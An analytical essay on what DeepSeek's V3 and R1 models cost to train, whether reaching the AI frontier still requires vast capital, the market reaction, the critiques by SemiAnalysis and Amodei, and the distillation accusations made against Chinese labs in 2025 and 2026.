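R1 roughly matched o1 in mathematics and contest programming. It trailed o1 on science and, by a wide margin, on factual recall. In practical software work, R1 improved only slightly on V3. DeepSeek explained that it had done little RL on such tasks because checking each answer takes too long.

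DeepSeek chose the tests, and it took o1's scores from OpenAI's reports because o1 was hard to access from mainland China. Epoch AI counted 11 results that DeepSeek gave for both models and found o1 ahead on six. It expected o1 to be somewhat better overall, since labs tend to publish results that flatter their own models, but thought the two would be comparable for most uses. Two other comparisons support this. R1 solved 75% of the AIME 2025 questions, which came out after DeepSeek had trained it, and o1 solved 80%. On January 24, R1 shared first place with o1 and an experimental Google model in Chatbot Arena's style-adjusted ranking, which is based on people's votes between anonymous answers.

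R1 gave much better evidence than V3 for the second claim about cheap training, that matching today's frontier takes little capital. It came close to o1 about four months after OpenAI released the preview, at least in the areas where reasoning helps most. DeepSeek also charged only $2.20 per million output tokens, compared with $60 for o1, although Epoch AI attributed most of that gap to OpenAI's profit margins.

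### The $294,000

In January 2025, DeepSeek did not disclose what R1 had cost to train. Press reports filled the gap with V3's figure. McKenna (2025), in *Everyone is freaking out about Chinese AI startup DeepSeek*, for example, wrote that DeepSeek put R1's cost at under $6 million, or 3% to 5% of what o1 had reportedly cost, which implies a figure for o1 of up to about $200 million. The actual numbers came with the *Nature* version in September:

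| Item | H800 GPU-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Training R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Creating training examples | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| Training R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Total | 147,000 | $294,000 |

The hours are consistent with the rest of DeepSeek's account. It used 512 chips for about 198 hours to train R1-Zero and about 80 hours to train R1. The price is also plausible for the amount of text involved. If R1-Zero's 5.3 million answers averaged 10,000 tokens, a customer would have paid about $59,000 to generate them at V3's standard price, which leaves plenty of room for the cost of updating the model. Epoch AI's January estimate of about $1 million for the RL was too high, mainly because Epoch assumed 65,536 answers per training step, 128 times the real number.

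But the $294,000 covers only the training added on top of V3. A lab starting from scratch would first have to train V3-Base, and R1-Zero could not have learned much without it. Adding V3's 2,788,000 GPU-hours brings the total to 2,935,000 hours, or $5.87 million, of which R1 accounts for 5%. So "under $6 million" turned out to be about right for the two models' training runs combined.

The new table also leaves out experiments, as V3's did. DeepSeek first tried its method on a 30-billion-parameter model, using older A100 chips. It also tried and gave up on rewarding individual steps of the reasoning, and on searching through possible solutions the way game-playing programs such as AlphaGo do.

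Some readers still mistook the cost of this one training stage for the full cost of the model. ITPro's *DeepSeek's R1 model training costs pour cold water* compared the $294,000 with a forecast by Dario Amodei of Anthropic that training a model could eventually cost more than $100 billion, and concluded that the forecast appeared to have been "completely shot down". But Amodei was predicting the cost of future frontier models, and the price of one training stage in 2025 is very weak evidence about that.

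### Why catching up was easy at that moment

When DeepSeek released R1, RL for reasoning was new, and every company was still spending little on it. Amodei argued in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that raising this spending from $100,000 to $1 million was enough for huge gains, so any company with a strong pretrained model could produce a good reasoning model. He called this a "crossover point" and expected it to end once the leading companies scaled up RL.

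If each tenfold increase in RL compute brings a similar improvement, going from $100,000 to $1 million costs an extra $900,000, which a small lab can afford, while going from $100 million to $1 billion costs an extra $900 million. So while every lab is still near the low end of RL spending, a small budget buys nearly as much improvement as a large one.

Amodei runs a company that raises billions on the premise that frontier AI is expensive, so his word alone isn't enough, but other evidence points the same way. According to The Decoder's *Compute scaling drives reasoning model gains but cannot last forever*, the reasoning stages of models at the time typically took 10^23 to 10^24 FLOP, while the largest training runs took over 10^26, at least a hundred times as much. Epoch AI's *The promise of reasoning models* called it remarkable how well the method had worked with so little compute.

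The leaders scaled up quickly. OpenAI said it had used ten times as much training compute for its next reasoning model, o3, as for o1, and Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* notes that o3 came out only four months after o1. The philosopher Toby Ord found that the performance of GPT-5, released later in 2025, was consistent with a further tenfold increase in RL. Outsiders do not know what OpenAI's RL stage for o1 cost, but if it was about the same as R1's $0.3 million, two tenfold increases would have raised it to about $30 million.

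R1 therefore shows that in January 2025 a follower could match the public frontier in reasoning for little money. The argument that frontier AI requires vast capital depends more on how often such opportunities arise. If a powerful new method appears every year or two and costs little to exploit at first, an efficient lab with a good base model could catch up each time. It would still need an up-to-date base model, and it would fall behind between new methods.

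### The market's reaction

Investors reacted a week after the release. On Monday, January 27, Nvidia's shares fell 17% and the company lost $589 billion in market value. This was the largest one-day loss in US stock market history, according to a Bloomberg report in The Edge Singapore, and more than double the previous record of $279 billion, set by Nvidia the previous September. Other chipmakers' shares fell by double-digit percentages, as Nusca (2025) reported in Fortune, and the Nasdaq dropped more than 3%.

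Shareholders feared that AI companies would buy fewer chips. *Nvidia sheds $589 billion in market cap on DeepSeek concerns* (2025), a report by Investing.com, linked the fall in Nvidia's value to doubts about the heavy recent spending on AI infrastructure. (Nvidia praised R1 as an "excellent AI advancement".) DeepSeek had published V3's training cost a month earlier without a comparable effect on the market. R1 probably made the difference because investors could now associate that low figure with a model that rivaled OpenAI's best.

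Prominent people in the industry took R1 seriously as a competitor. Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist, called it "AI's Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that beat the United States into space in 1957. Alexandr Wang, the head of Scale AI, said his company's tests had confirmed that R1 could compete with or outperform the top American models, though he doubted DeepSeek's account of its chips. McKenna wrote that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta had reportedly set up "war rooms" of engineers to study how DeepSeek had done it.

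Andreessen and Wang were talking about competition, and neither remark amounts to a claim that large budgets are pointless. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025), published two days after the crash, came closer to that claim. It described the American industry as assuming that advanced models require "truly massive amounts of computing power", and argued that Chinese engineers were upending that assumption.

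### The strongest case that capital no longer mattered

At its strongest, the low-capital case combines the evidence from V3 and R1:

1. DeepSeek matched the best public reasoning model, on many tests, about four months after OpenAI first previewed the technology.
2. The training runs cost about $6 million, which donors could pay.
3. DeepSeek managed this under US export limits on chips, so a lab with free access to better hardware should find it easier.
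4. DeepSeek gave away the model and explained its methods, so the next lab can start from what DeepSeek already paid for.
5. A small lab can therefore work at the frontier without raising billions, and investors have less reason to supply billions if a rival can soon match what they paid for.

The case is strong in large part because DeepSeek had limited access to chips. It trained on slowed-down H800s, and the US government banned even those from sale to China in October 2023. Brookings argued that the shortage helped, because companies with unlimited computing have little reason to use it carefully, while DeepSeek's engineers had to find efficient methods. If that is right, a large budget may even be a disadvantage.

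V3's design only partly supports this. DeepSeek's work on communication between chips largely made up for the H800's slow links, but the biggest saving came from the mixture-of-experts design, which would be just as valuable to a company with plenty of chips. Amodei also denied that DeepSeek had much less computing power than American labs.

Publication is perhaps the most important part of the case for a charity. Because R1's parameters are freely available, a new lab does not need $6 million to obtain a model of that quality. It can download R1 and spend its money on further training or safety research. It also has a recipe that requires hard questions, a reliable way to check answers and enough computing for RL, but not large collections of human-written reasoning. Other groups soon built on it. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reported in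 September 2025 that people had downloaded R1 10.9 million times. Huan Sun of Ohio State University said that almost all of that year's work on RL for language models might have drawn on R1 in some way. Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, who reviewed the paper, said that other labs' replication attempts supported the recipe.

But open methods also help rich labs. RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) pointed out that companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, each with access to hundreds of thousands of advanced chips, could use the same discoveries to train still more powerful models. A published method makes matching R1 cheaper for everyone, but it gives a small lab no advantage over a large one in building more capable models.

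Followers may threaten premise 3 of the capital-requirement argument by catching up before investors earn their money back, even if small labs go no further. OpenAI had o1 for only a few months before a free model with similar abilities appeared. If that kept happening, the leaders would need customers who would pay a large premium for a model that is a few months ahead, or investors willing to fund them without such customers.

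## February 2025: what the $5.6 million left out

The low-capital case depends on its second step, the claim that DeepSeek's training runs cost about $6 million, a sum donors could pay. Within two weeks of R1's release, critics had challenged that step in two ways. SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry analysis firm, argued that DeepSeek had spent hundreds of times as much. Dario Amodei of Anthropic accepted the figure but argued that training costs had been falling so fast that a model like V3 was to be expected at about that price.

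### The bill for the whole company

Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), in SemiAnalysis's *DeepSeek Debates*, compared the $6 million to one item on a product's bill of materials. They estimated that DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 of Nvidia's Hopper chips, a family that includes the H100 and versions made for China. By their estimate, about 10,000 were H800s, the type DeepSeek used for V3, and about 10,000 were H100s. The rest would be H20s, which are worse for training but which Nvidia could still legally sell to China. They estimated that the servers cost about $1.6 billion to buy and $944 million to operate.

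These numbers are the firm's estimates, not figures from DeepSeek's accounts. The firm used its own model of the AI chip market to estimate how many chips DeepSeek could use, then estimated what they would cost to buy and run. The purchase price works out at $32,000 per chip, including servers, which is plausible given that a single H100 sold for around $30,000. Patel and colleagues were more confident of a lower figure. They were sure that DeepSeek had spent well over $500 million on hardware in its history.

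The $944 million must cover several years. Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models*, a newsletter post by AI researcher Nathan Lambert, put costs such as electricity at over $10 million a year for a cluster of 10,000 chips, or about $50 million for 50,000. Even if buildings, staff and repairs brought the total to $200 million a year, $944 million would last almost five years. Tom's Hardware's *DeepSeek might not be as disruptive as claimed* nevertheless said DeepSeek had already spent the $944 million.

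V3's final training run would have used about 0.6% of this capacity, or 2.8 million of the 438 million GPU-hours that fifty thousand chips provide in a year. The rest was available for experiments, for serving users and for failed or unreleased models. The relevant cost therefore depends on what a lab wants to do. It can repeat V3 from the published recipe for the price of one run and some good engineers, but to invent the next V3 it has to pay for the experiments too.

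Interconnects estimated that the pretraining experiments for V3 took two to four times as much compute as the final run. For comparison, Lambert's own team had fine-tuned about 1,000 models to settle the recipe for Tülu 3, and a table like DeepSeek's would have counted one of them. The newsletter also estimated the cost of running DeepSeek for a year, staff included, at closer to $500 million than to the $5.5 million in the headlines. So V3, like GPT-4, has several defensible price tags:

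| What the figure covers | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Final training run, at rental prices | $5.6 million |
| Final run plus pretraining experiments, at rental prices | $17–28 million |
| One year of running the company | about $500 million |
| Buying all the servers DeepSeek could use | about $1.6 billion |

DeepSeek had never claimed that $5.6 million was its total cost. Interconnects later added a note that acknowledged the disclaimer in the technical report and said its complaint was about how the public had read the number. Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1* also warned that its cost estimates ignore experiments, salaries and overheads. Patel and colleagues called the $6 million "wrong", but that is fair only as a comment on the headlines.

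### How good is the estimate?

Several of the chip counts came from the same source, so their agreement adds little confidence. ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*, which introduces a translated interview with the company's founder, cited a guess of more than 50,000 Hopper chips by Dylan Patel, the first author of the SemiAnalysis article. Amodei also relied on SemiAnalysis. He had spoken of 50,000 H100s in interviews, but later corrected this to a mixture of chip types. Interconnects gave a range of 20,000 to 50,000, citing Patel for the upper end, but counted in equivalents of the A100, an older chip about a third as fast as the H100.

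The types of chip also mattered politically, because the US government had never allowed H100s to be sold to China. Fortune (2025) reported that Alexandr Wang of Scale AI accused DeepSeek of using advanced chips in violation of export rules, and that Elon Musk replied "Obviously" to a clip of the interview. Nvidia said that DeepSeek's work complied fully with the rules. According to ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*, leaked minutes of a 2026 investor meeting record DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, saying the company could "acquire some noncompliant chips". The remark makes it more believable that DeepSeek had H100s, but does not show how many it had in January 2025.

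Another problem is that DeepSeek shared the chips with its funder, High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund that Liang also founded. High-Flyer used some of them for trading, so charging all 50,000 to DeepSeek overstates its costs. The overstatement may be small. Liang told the journalist Lily Yu (2023), in *The Madness of High-Flyer*, that a fund doing only quantitative investing would need just a few chips.

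SemiAnalysis also guessed wrongly about why DeepSeek had left R1's training compute out of its paper. Patel and colleagues wrote that the figure would reveal more chips than the company admitted to having, but the figure DeepSeek published that September was only about a twentieth of V3's.

High-Flyer's earlier purchases give a minimum estimate of its hardware spending that doesn't depend on SemiAnalysis. Yu reported that the fund had spent about 200 million yuan on a cluster of 1,100 chips and, two years later, 1 billion yuan on one with about 10,000 A100s. Together, the two clusters cost roughly $175 million, or about 30 times as much as V3's final run. That total excludes the H800s that DeepSeek used for V3. Even if the count of 50,000 is far too high, DeepSeek had access to equipment worth hundreds of millions of dollars.

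### Comparing one company with another

Amodei valued the 50,000 chips at about $1 billion and guessed that the major American labs had only two or three times as many. He concluded that DeepSeek's total spending was "not vastly different" from theirs. That looks too strong, at least for OpenAI. If the servers last four years and the $944 million covers the same period, SemiAnalysis's estimate comes to about $640 million a year, whereas Epoch AI's estimates of OpenAI's computing costs in 2024 add up to $6.8 billion.

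On these figures, DeepSeek cost about a tenth as much to run as OpenAI. That is still a large saving, but it is far smaller than the one people calculated by comparing the cost of DeepSeek's final training run with another company's entire budget.

Five hundred million dollars a year is also too much for most charities. At that rate, DeepSeek would have used up OpenAI's $137 million in early cash donations in a little over three months. But High-Flyer funded DeepSeek, which had no outside investors and did not depend on customers. Liang told Yu in 2023 that venture capital firms were reluctant to fund research because they wanted commercial products quickly and a way to sell their stakes. He added that High-Flyer gave hundreds of millions of yuan a year to public welfare organizations and could redirect that money if necessary.

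DeepSeek's history therefore counts against premise 3 of the capital-requirement argument, that only investors and customers can supply enough money, at least as much as it counts against premise 2. One rich patron's money was enough to develop V3 and R1, although DeepSeek turned to outside investors in 2026. A safety-focused lab with such a patron could have done the same, but few patrons can spare half a billion dollars a year.

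### Was V3 simply on trend?

Amodei also compared V3 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic had trained nine to twelve months earlier. His argument runs as follows:

1. The cost of training a model to a given level falls about fourfold a year, as methods and hardware improve.
2. By the end of 2024, matching Sonnet should therefore have cost three to four times less than training Sonnet had.
3. V3 was worse than Sonnet by about a factor of two on the scaling curve, meaning that even with the older methods a model as good as V3 would have needed only half of Sonnet's budget.
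4. An ordinary follower should therefore have been able to train V3 for about an eighth of what the American models had cost.

The expected saving is r^t × g, where r is the factor by which cost falls each year, t is the number of years between the two models, and g is the gap in quality. With r = 4, t between 0.75 and 1, and g = 2, the expected saving is a factor of 5.7 to 8.

The trend predicts that V3 would cost 5.7 to 8 times less to train than Sonnet, so V3's $5.6 million was on trend if Sonnet cost between $32 million and $45 million. V3 was more expensive than predicted if Sonnet cost less than that, and cheaper if Sonnet cost more. Amodei disclosed only that Sonnet had cost "a few $10M's", which could be below or above that range. He knew the exact price and judged V3 to be "on-trend at best", but nobody outside Anthropic could check.

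The result also depends heavily on the other two inputs:

| Assumptions | Expected saving | V3 beats the trend if Sonnet cost more than |
|---|---|---|
| Fourfold a year, V3 behind by a factor of two | 5.7–8 times | $32–45 million |
| Fourfold a year, V3 as good as Sonnet | 2.8–4 times | $16–22 million |
| Halving every eight months (Ho and colleagues), V3 behind by a factor of two | 4.4–5.7 times | $24–32 million |
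| Tenfold a year (Epoch AI's best guess), V3 behind by a factor of two | 11–20 times | $63–112 million |

The weakest input to Amodei's comparison is the quality gap between V3 and Sonnet. He thought a factor of two was generous to V3, citing internal and external tests and Sonnet's strength in practical coding. In DeepSeek's tests, V3 beat Sonnet in mathematics and contest programming but trailed it on science questions and software repair. The programmer Simon Willison described the models as comparable. If they were equally good, V3 clearly beat Amodei's trend unless Sonnet cost less than about $22 million.

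The yearly rate is also a guess. Amodei started from a 2020 estimate of 1.68 times a year, which left out hardware and some kinds of efficiency, and assumed that progress had since sped up. He pointed out that Sonnet, released 15 months after GPT-4, was a better model at about a tenth of the price to customers. At a fourfold yearly fall, the drop over 15 months would be only 5.7-fold. But prices include profit margins, so they can fall faster than costs.

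Amodei had an interest in this conclusion both as a competitor and because he wrote the essay to argue for tighter controls on chip exports to China. That case is easier to make if DeepSeek succeeded because of plentiful chips and an industry-wide trend rather than ingenuity that export controls can't restrict. In the LessWrong discussion *Dario Amodei on DeepSeek and Export Controls*, one commenter found it strange that the essay never mentioned R1-Zero, arguably DeepSeek's most original result.

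The training cost he gave for Sonnet is more awkward for Anthropic. In 2023 he had forecast that the most expensive models of 2024 would cost $1 billion to train, yet Sonnet, one of the best models released that year, cost a few tens of millions. Patel and colleagues asked why Anthropic then needed billions from Google and Amazon, and answered that it had to run experiments, design new architectures, gather data and pay staff. Much of the money surely went there, but that doesn't prove a leaner company would have had to spend as much, and DeepSeek is some evidence that it wouldn't.

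If Amodei was right that V3 was exactly on trend, then DeepSeek had no special trick, and any competent lab could expect to do the same. At the rate he gave, a model as good as V3 should have cost about $1.4 million to train a year later. His argument therefore makes V3 less impressive, but it supports the first claim about cheap training, that reaching a past frontier level generally takes little capital.

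Amodei attributed R1 to a "crossover point", an early period when every lab's spending on reinforcement learning was low enough for a newcomer to match. Patel and colleagues gave much the same explanation and added the example of Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, a reasoning model that Google had released a month before R1. It was cheaper to use than R1 and scored higher on the three benchmarks that Google reported. Google has plenty of capital, but one would expect several companies to reach similar results within months if the new method was easy to pick up. Patel and colleagues expected followers to take longer to catch up as the leaders spent more.

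### What it cost to discover the methods

If experiments account for most of a lab's computing, the argument that frontier AI requires vast capital depends partly on how much computing it takes to find a better method. Barnett (2025) tried to measure this in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*. Barnett, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety nonprofit, wanted to know whether governments could slow algorithmic progress by limiting researchers' compute.

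He listed 36 pretraining innovations that Meta used in Llama 3 or DeepSeek used in V3. They range from the transformer itself to ways of splitting a model across many chips. For each, he went back to the paper that introduced it and added up the compute for every model its researchers trained, including the ablation experiments. He also recorded how powerful their hardware was. The last column here converts some of his estimates into dollars at the rate DeepSeek achieved in pretraining V3, about $1.6 million per 10^24 FLOP:

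| Innovation | Year | Compute (FLOP) | Cost at V3's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 2017 | 4.0 × 10^19 | $65 |
| FlashAttention (a faster way to compute attention) | 2022 | 6.2 × 10^20 | $1,000 |
| DeepSeek's method for balancing experts | 2024 | 2.8 × 10^21 | $4,500 |
| DeepSeek's mixture-of-experts design | 2024 | 1.2 × 10^23 | $190,000 |
| Multi-head latent attention | 2024 | 1.6 × 10^23 | $250,000 |
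| Predicting several tokens at once (original paper) | 2024 | 3.9 × 10^23 | $620,000 |

The researchers paid more than this at the time, because older chips did less work per dollar, but the amounts are still tiny. Barnett's estimates for all 36 innovations add up to about 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP, less than half of what DeepSeek used to pretrain V3. That much compute would cost about $2.4 million at V3's rate, and the five innovations that DeepSeek developed itself account for about $0.9 million of it.

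Barnett then found that about half of the innovations needed no more compute than OpenAI had used to train GPT-2 in 2019, and about half needed hardware no more powerful than eight H100s. Nine of the 36 took a negligible number of operations, because they produce mathematically identical results faster and researchers can check them without training a model. Some of those nine still required a lot of hardware, equivalent in one case to about 480 H100s. He concluded that limits on compute alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that export controls probably wouldn't slow it much in China.

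This is good news for small labs, up to a point. Barnett classed seven of the 36 innovations as academic work, so a group doesn't need a frontier budget to find something that frontier labs will use. Small labs can also use what others publish. Of the 17 innovations he listed for V3, 12 came from outside DeepSeek, and the true outside share is probably higher because companies tend to cite their own work.

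But Barnett counted only the experiments reported in papers about ideas that worked. He left out failed ideas, earlier work that each paper built on, and later tests at larger scale. For example, the published experiments on multi-head latent attention would cost $250,000, but Liang said that DeepSeek formed a team for it and spent months getting it to work. If Interconnects was right that V3's experiments took two to four times the compute of the final run, they cost $11 million to $22 million, more than ten times as much as the published experiments behind all five of DeepSeek's own innovations. A large lab can afford many more failures, and it can test more of its promising ideas at the scale where they have to work. Barnett's sample also excludes reinforcement learning and any innovations that closed labs kept secret.

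Among innovations that used a significant amount of compute, the amount used was also rising quickly, by a factor of 2.5 a year (95% confidence interval 1.9 to 3.4). Computing per dollar rose by a factor of only about 1.3 a year, so the cost nearly doubled annually. If compute use keeps growing at this rate, the median for this group will reach 10^24 FLOP in 2028, or $1.6 million at V3's rate, and a typical innovation will need hardware equal to about 1,000 H100s. A well-funded nonprofit could still rent that much hardware. The growth may also be partly by choice, since Barnett found that researchers with more hardware ran larger experiments whether or not they needed to.

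Cheap discoveries help a small lab contribute to the frontier more than they help it stay there, because competitors can copy its methods. Patel and colleagues expected Western labs to copy DeepSeek's published improvements almost immediately.

### Liang on money and chips

In May 2023, before DeepSeek released any of these models, Liang told Yu that replicating an existing model from public papers and code would cost very little, since it might take only a few attempts. Research cost more, he said, because it required all kinds of experiments and comparisons, and researchers always wanted more compute.

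In the July 2024 interview that ChinaTalk translated, he said that DeepSeek had no short-term plans to raise capital. "Money has never been the problem for us," he said; the problem was the ban on shipping advanced chips to China. He also denied that more investment produces more innovation, arguing that if it did, the big companies would already have a monopoly on innovation.

Money was no problem for Liang because he had a hedge fund behind him, which ChinaTalk described as last valued at $8 billion, not because frontier AI is cheap. He also said that the best Chinese labs needed about four times as much computing power as the best labs abroad to get the same result. He attributed half of the gap to model design and training and half to less efficient use of data. DeepSeek was trying to close that gap through research, and it let its staff use the training cluster without asking for approval,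 which only a company with chips to spare can do.

Liang's complaint about chips supports the view that compute limits what a lab can do. Export controls kept DeepSeek from spending more of its money on advanced chips. An American nonprofit faces no such ban, but it has to find the money to buy or rent them, so if it lacks compute, that is mostly because it lacks capital.

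## 2025 and 2026: how much cheap models owe to distillation

Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. A lab that is short of compute can save some by distilling a model that another company has already trained. OpenAI, Anthropic and the US government have accused DeepSeek and other Chinese labs of doing this to American models on a large scale. If they are right, American companies paid for part of the work that made the Chinese models good, and the Chinese labs' training costs don't include it.

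### Learning from a teacher's answers

At each step, a language model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary and then draws one. Suppose that after the words "The capital of Australia is", the teacher gives Canberra a probability of 90%, Sydney 7% and Melbourne 3%. A developer who can see these numbers can train the student to reproduce all of them, by minimizing

L = −Σ p(v) × log q(v)

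where p(v) is the teacher's probability for token v, q(v) is the student's, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. A single sentence then teaches the student the right answer and also which wrong answers are plausible.

A developer who has only the teacher's written text cannot compute this sum. The text shows only the token the teacher wrote, probably "Canberra", and the developer trains the student to give that token a higher probability, as in pretraining. The loss is −log q(y), where y is that token. Because the teacher writes each token v with probability p(v), the average of −log q(y) over many answers is L. Written answers therefore push the student towards the same target with more noise, which more text makes up for.

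To get the teacher's full probabilities, a developer needs its parameters or a provider willing to report the probabilities, and companies that sell access to a model usually return only a few at most. They do have to return the text, because customers are paying for it, so an ordinary paid account is enough for distillation, even where the terms of service forbid using the answers to train a competitor. But a company can hide part of the text, as OpenAI did with o1's chain of thought, which is the most useful part for training a student model to reason. In January 2025, R1 and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking both showed their chains of thought.

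### Three cheap students

Three groups used distillation to make reasoning models that month, all starting from Alibaba's open-weight Qwen2.5 models.

DeepSeek itself distilled R1 into six smaller models, four from the Qwen2.5 family and two from Meta's Llama family, ranging from 1.5 billion to 70 billion parameters. It fine-tuned them on the 800,000 examples it had collected for the third stage of R1's training. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, each model went through the examples two or three times. DeepSeek did not publish the cost, but the examples total 4.3 billion tokens, so the rule of thumb for training compute gives about 2 × 10^21 FLOP for the 32-billion-parameter model. At the rate DeepSeek achieved in pretraining V3, that would cost roughly $3,000.

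NovaSky, a team at the University of California, Berkeley, spent less than $450 fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 17,000 examples, which took 19 hours on eight H100 chips. According to NovaSky's *Sky-T1*, the team made the examples by having QwQ-32B-Preview, an open-weight reasoning model from Alibaba, solve mathematics, programming and science problems. It discarded the wrong solutions and used a small OpenAI model to tidy up the rest.

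Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, wanted to find the simplest recipe that would work. They built their training set in three steps:

1. They collected 59,029 questions, mostly in mathematics, and had Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking write out its reasoning and an answer for each.
2. They removed badly formatted examples and every question that either of two ordinary Qwen models could already solve, which left 24,496.
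3. They chose 1,000 examples across 50 subjects, favoring those with long reasoning.

Fine-tuning on the 1,000 examples took 26 minutes on 16 H100s. That is 7 GPU-hours, or about $21 at the price of about $3 per GPU-hour that NovaSky used. Muennighoff and colleagues also made the finished model reason for longer. When it was about to stop, they blocked the end marker and inserted the word "Wait", which often led it to check its work and correct a mistake. This raised its score on AIME 2024 from 50.0% to 56.7%.

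The table uses the scores that Muennighoff and colleagues compiled:

| Model | Teacher | Examples | Cost of fine-tuning | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | – | – | – | 26.7% | 84.0% | 49.0% |
| Sky-T1 | QwQ-32B-Preview | 17,000 | $450 | 43.3% | 82.4% | 56.8% |
| s1 | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 1,000 | $21 | 56.7% | 93.0% | 59.6% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | R1 | 800,000 | about $3,000 | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
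| o1-preview | – | – | undisclosed | 44.6% | 85.5% | 73.3% |

Two of the three student models beat OpenAI's first reasoning model in mathematics, about four months after its release. All three trailed it by more than 11 points on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, probably because those questions depend more on knowledge, and a short round of fine-tuning adds little of it. The AIME scores are imprecise because the test has only 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 points. NovaSky measured the same Qwen model at 16.7% instead of 26.7%.

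### What the students took for granted

None of these prices includes the cost of training the base model. Alibaba trained Qwen2.5 on 18 trillion tokens, so by the rule of thumb the version with 32 billion parameters took about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP, slightly more than V3. At V3's rate, that much computing would cost about $5.5 million, which the $21 does not include.

Muennighoff and colleagues believe that Qwen had already learned to reason in pretraining and that their examples merely activated the ability. Their data supports this, since they graded only 53.6% of the training answers as correct, so Qwen was mostly learning a way of working rather than facts. Training on all 59,000 examples took 394 GPU-hours and brought no clear improvement. NovaSky had little success with weaker base models. A Qwen model with 14 billion parameters improved only from 42.6% to 46.3% on a programming test, and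 the smaller models often repeated themselves.

The students also needed a teacher, and each scored below its teacher on AIME: Sky-T1 got 43.3% to QwQ's 50.0%, s1 got 56.7% to Gemini's 60.0%, and DeepSeek's student got 72.6% to R1's 79.8%. DeepSeek also tried training the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model without a teacher, using R1-Zero's reinforcement learning (RL), but it reached only 47.0%. The survey *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) cites the same finding, that distillation worked better for small models than direct RL.

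### The accusations

In late January 2025, OpenAI said it had seen signs that DeepSeek had distilled its models, but it did not publish the evidence. In a February 2026 memo to a House committee on China, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American labs and of using distillation to train its next generation of models, Bloomberg reported in Taipei Times (2026). OpenAI also said that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect answers from American models automatically, according to a Reuters report in The News. DeepSeek did not immediately respond to Reuters.

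Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published eleven days later, attributes more than 16 million exchanges with Claude to DeepSeek and two other Chinese labs, Moonshot and MiniMax. Anthropic says DeepSeek asked Claude to write out the step-by-step reasoning behind finished answers, and to grade answers so that the grades could serve as rewards in reinforcement learning. Lawfare noted that Google also reported a case, involving 100,000 queries to Gemini. In written testimony for a House hearing that April, Mahmood named xAI as another accuser.

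The reported number of exchanges then grew. In June, Anthropic told US senators that Alibaba's Qwen lab had run nearly 29 million exchanges with Claude in about six weeks, as Constantin reported in *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* (2026). By September, Anthropic was describing five campaigns with nearly 200 million exchanges in all, according to Begeek's *La Chine au cœur de cinq campagnes visant à distiller Claude* (2026).

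| Company | Exchanges with Claude, according to Anthropic | When Anthropic disclosed them |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | February 2026 |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | February 2026 |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | February 2026 |
| Alibaba | nearly 29 million | June 2026 |
| Alibaba | 151 million | September 2026 |

The US government made the same accusation on September 8, when the NSA, CISA and FBI published a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). The agencies accuse six companies of distillation, which they call the "critical core" of how those companies develop models. They also call DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure misleading because it leaves out the true cost of data obtained by distillation. Ten days later, Martindale (2026) reported in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated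 distillation attacks* that China had threatened countermeasures if the United States tried to constrain Chinese models. At the end of the month, OpenAI accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation, according to Ruberry's *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (2026).

### The replies

DeepSeek gave its fullest answer in its revision of the R1 paper for *Nature*. It wrote that V3-Base had learned only from ordinary web pages and e-books, with no synthetic data. Some of those pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, so V3 might have learned from them indirectly. DeepSeek said it had not deliberately included such answers in the last phase of pretraining. Its statement covers only V3-Base, not whether it later trained newer models on answers from Claude or GPT.

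Others defended distillation. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), an article in China's state-run Global Times, quotes Tian Feng, a former research head at the Chinese AI company SenseTime. Tian said the whole industry uses distillation and that Anthropic was trying to "kick away the ladder". Alibaba had not responded to the newspaper's request for comment.

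Anthropic agrees that distillation is a legitimate technique, and says leading labs routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. It complains that the Chinese labs broke its terms of service and its ban on use from China to build competitors. Lichtenberg (2026) placed the case within a long-running debate over the line between fraud and standard practice.

### How much of this is evidence?

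The only admission came from DeepSeek, which said that V3's training data included some of OpenAI's answers found on the web. The counts are companies' allegations. Anthropic says it identified the labs from technical data about the requests, which it traced to specific researchers in DeepSeek's case, and that other companies had in some cases seen the same activity. But it has not published the underlying records, so outsiders cannot check its claims. SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, an October 2026 report by a Washington think tank that shares Anthropic's concern, says nobody has independently verified the numbers.

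Anthropic competes with these labs and advocates export controls on chips, and it argued in the same post that the distillation campaigns strengthen the case for controls. But several companies and three government agencies have made similar accusations, and distillation is cheap and effective, so at least one Chinese lab has very likely done it. It is much less clear how much distillation contributed to these labs' models.

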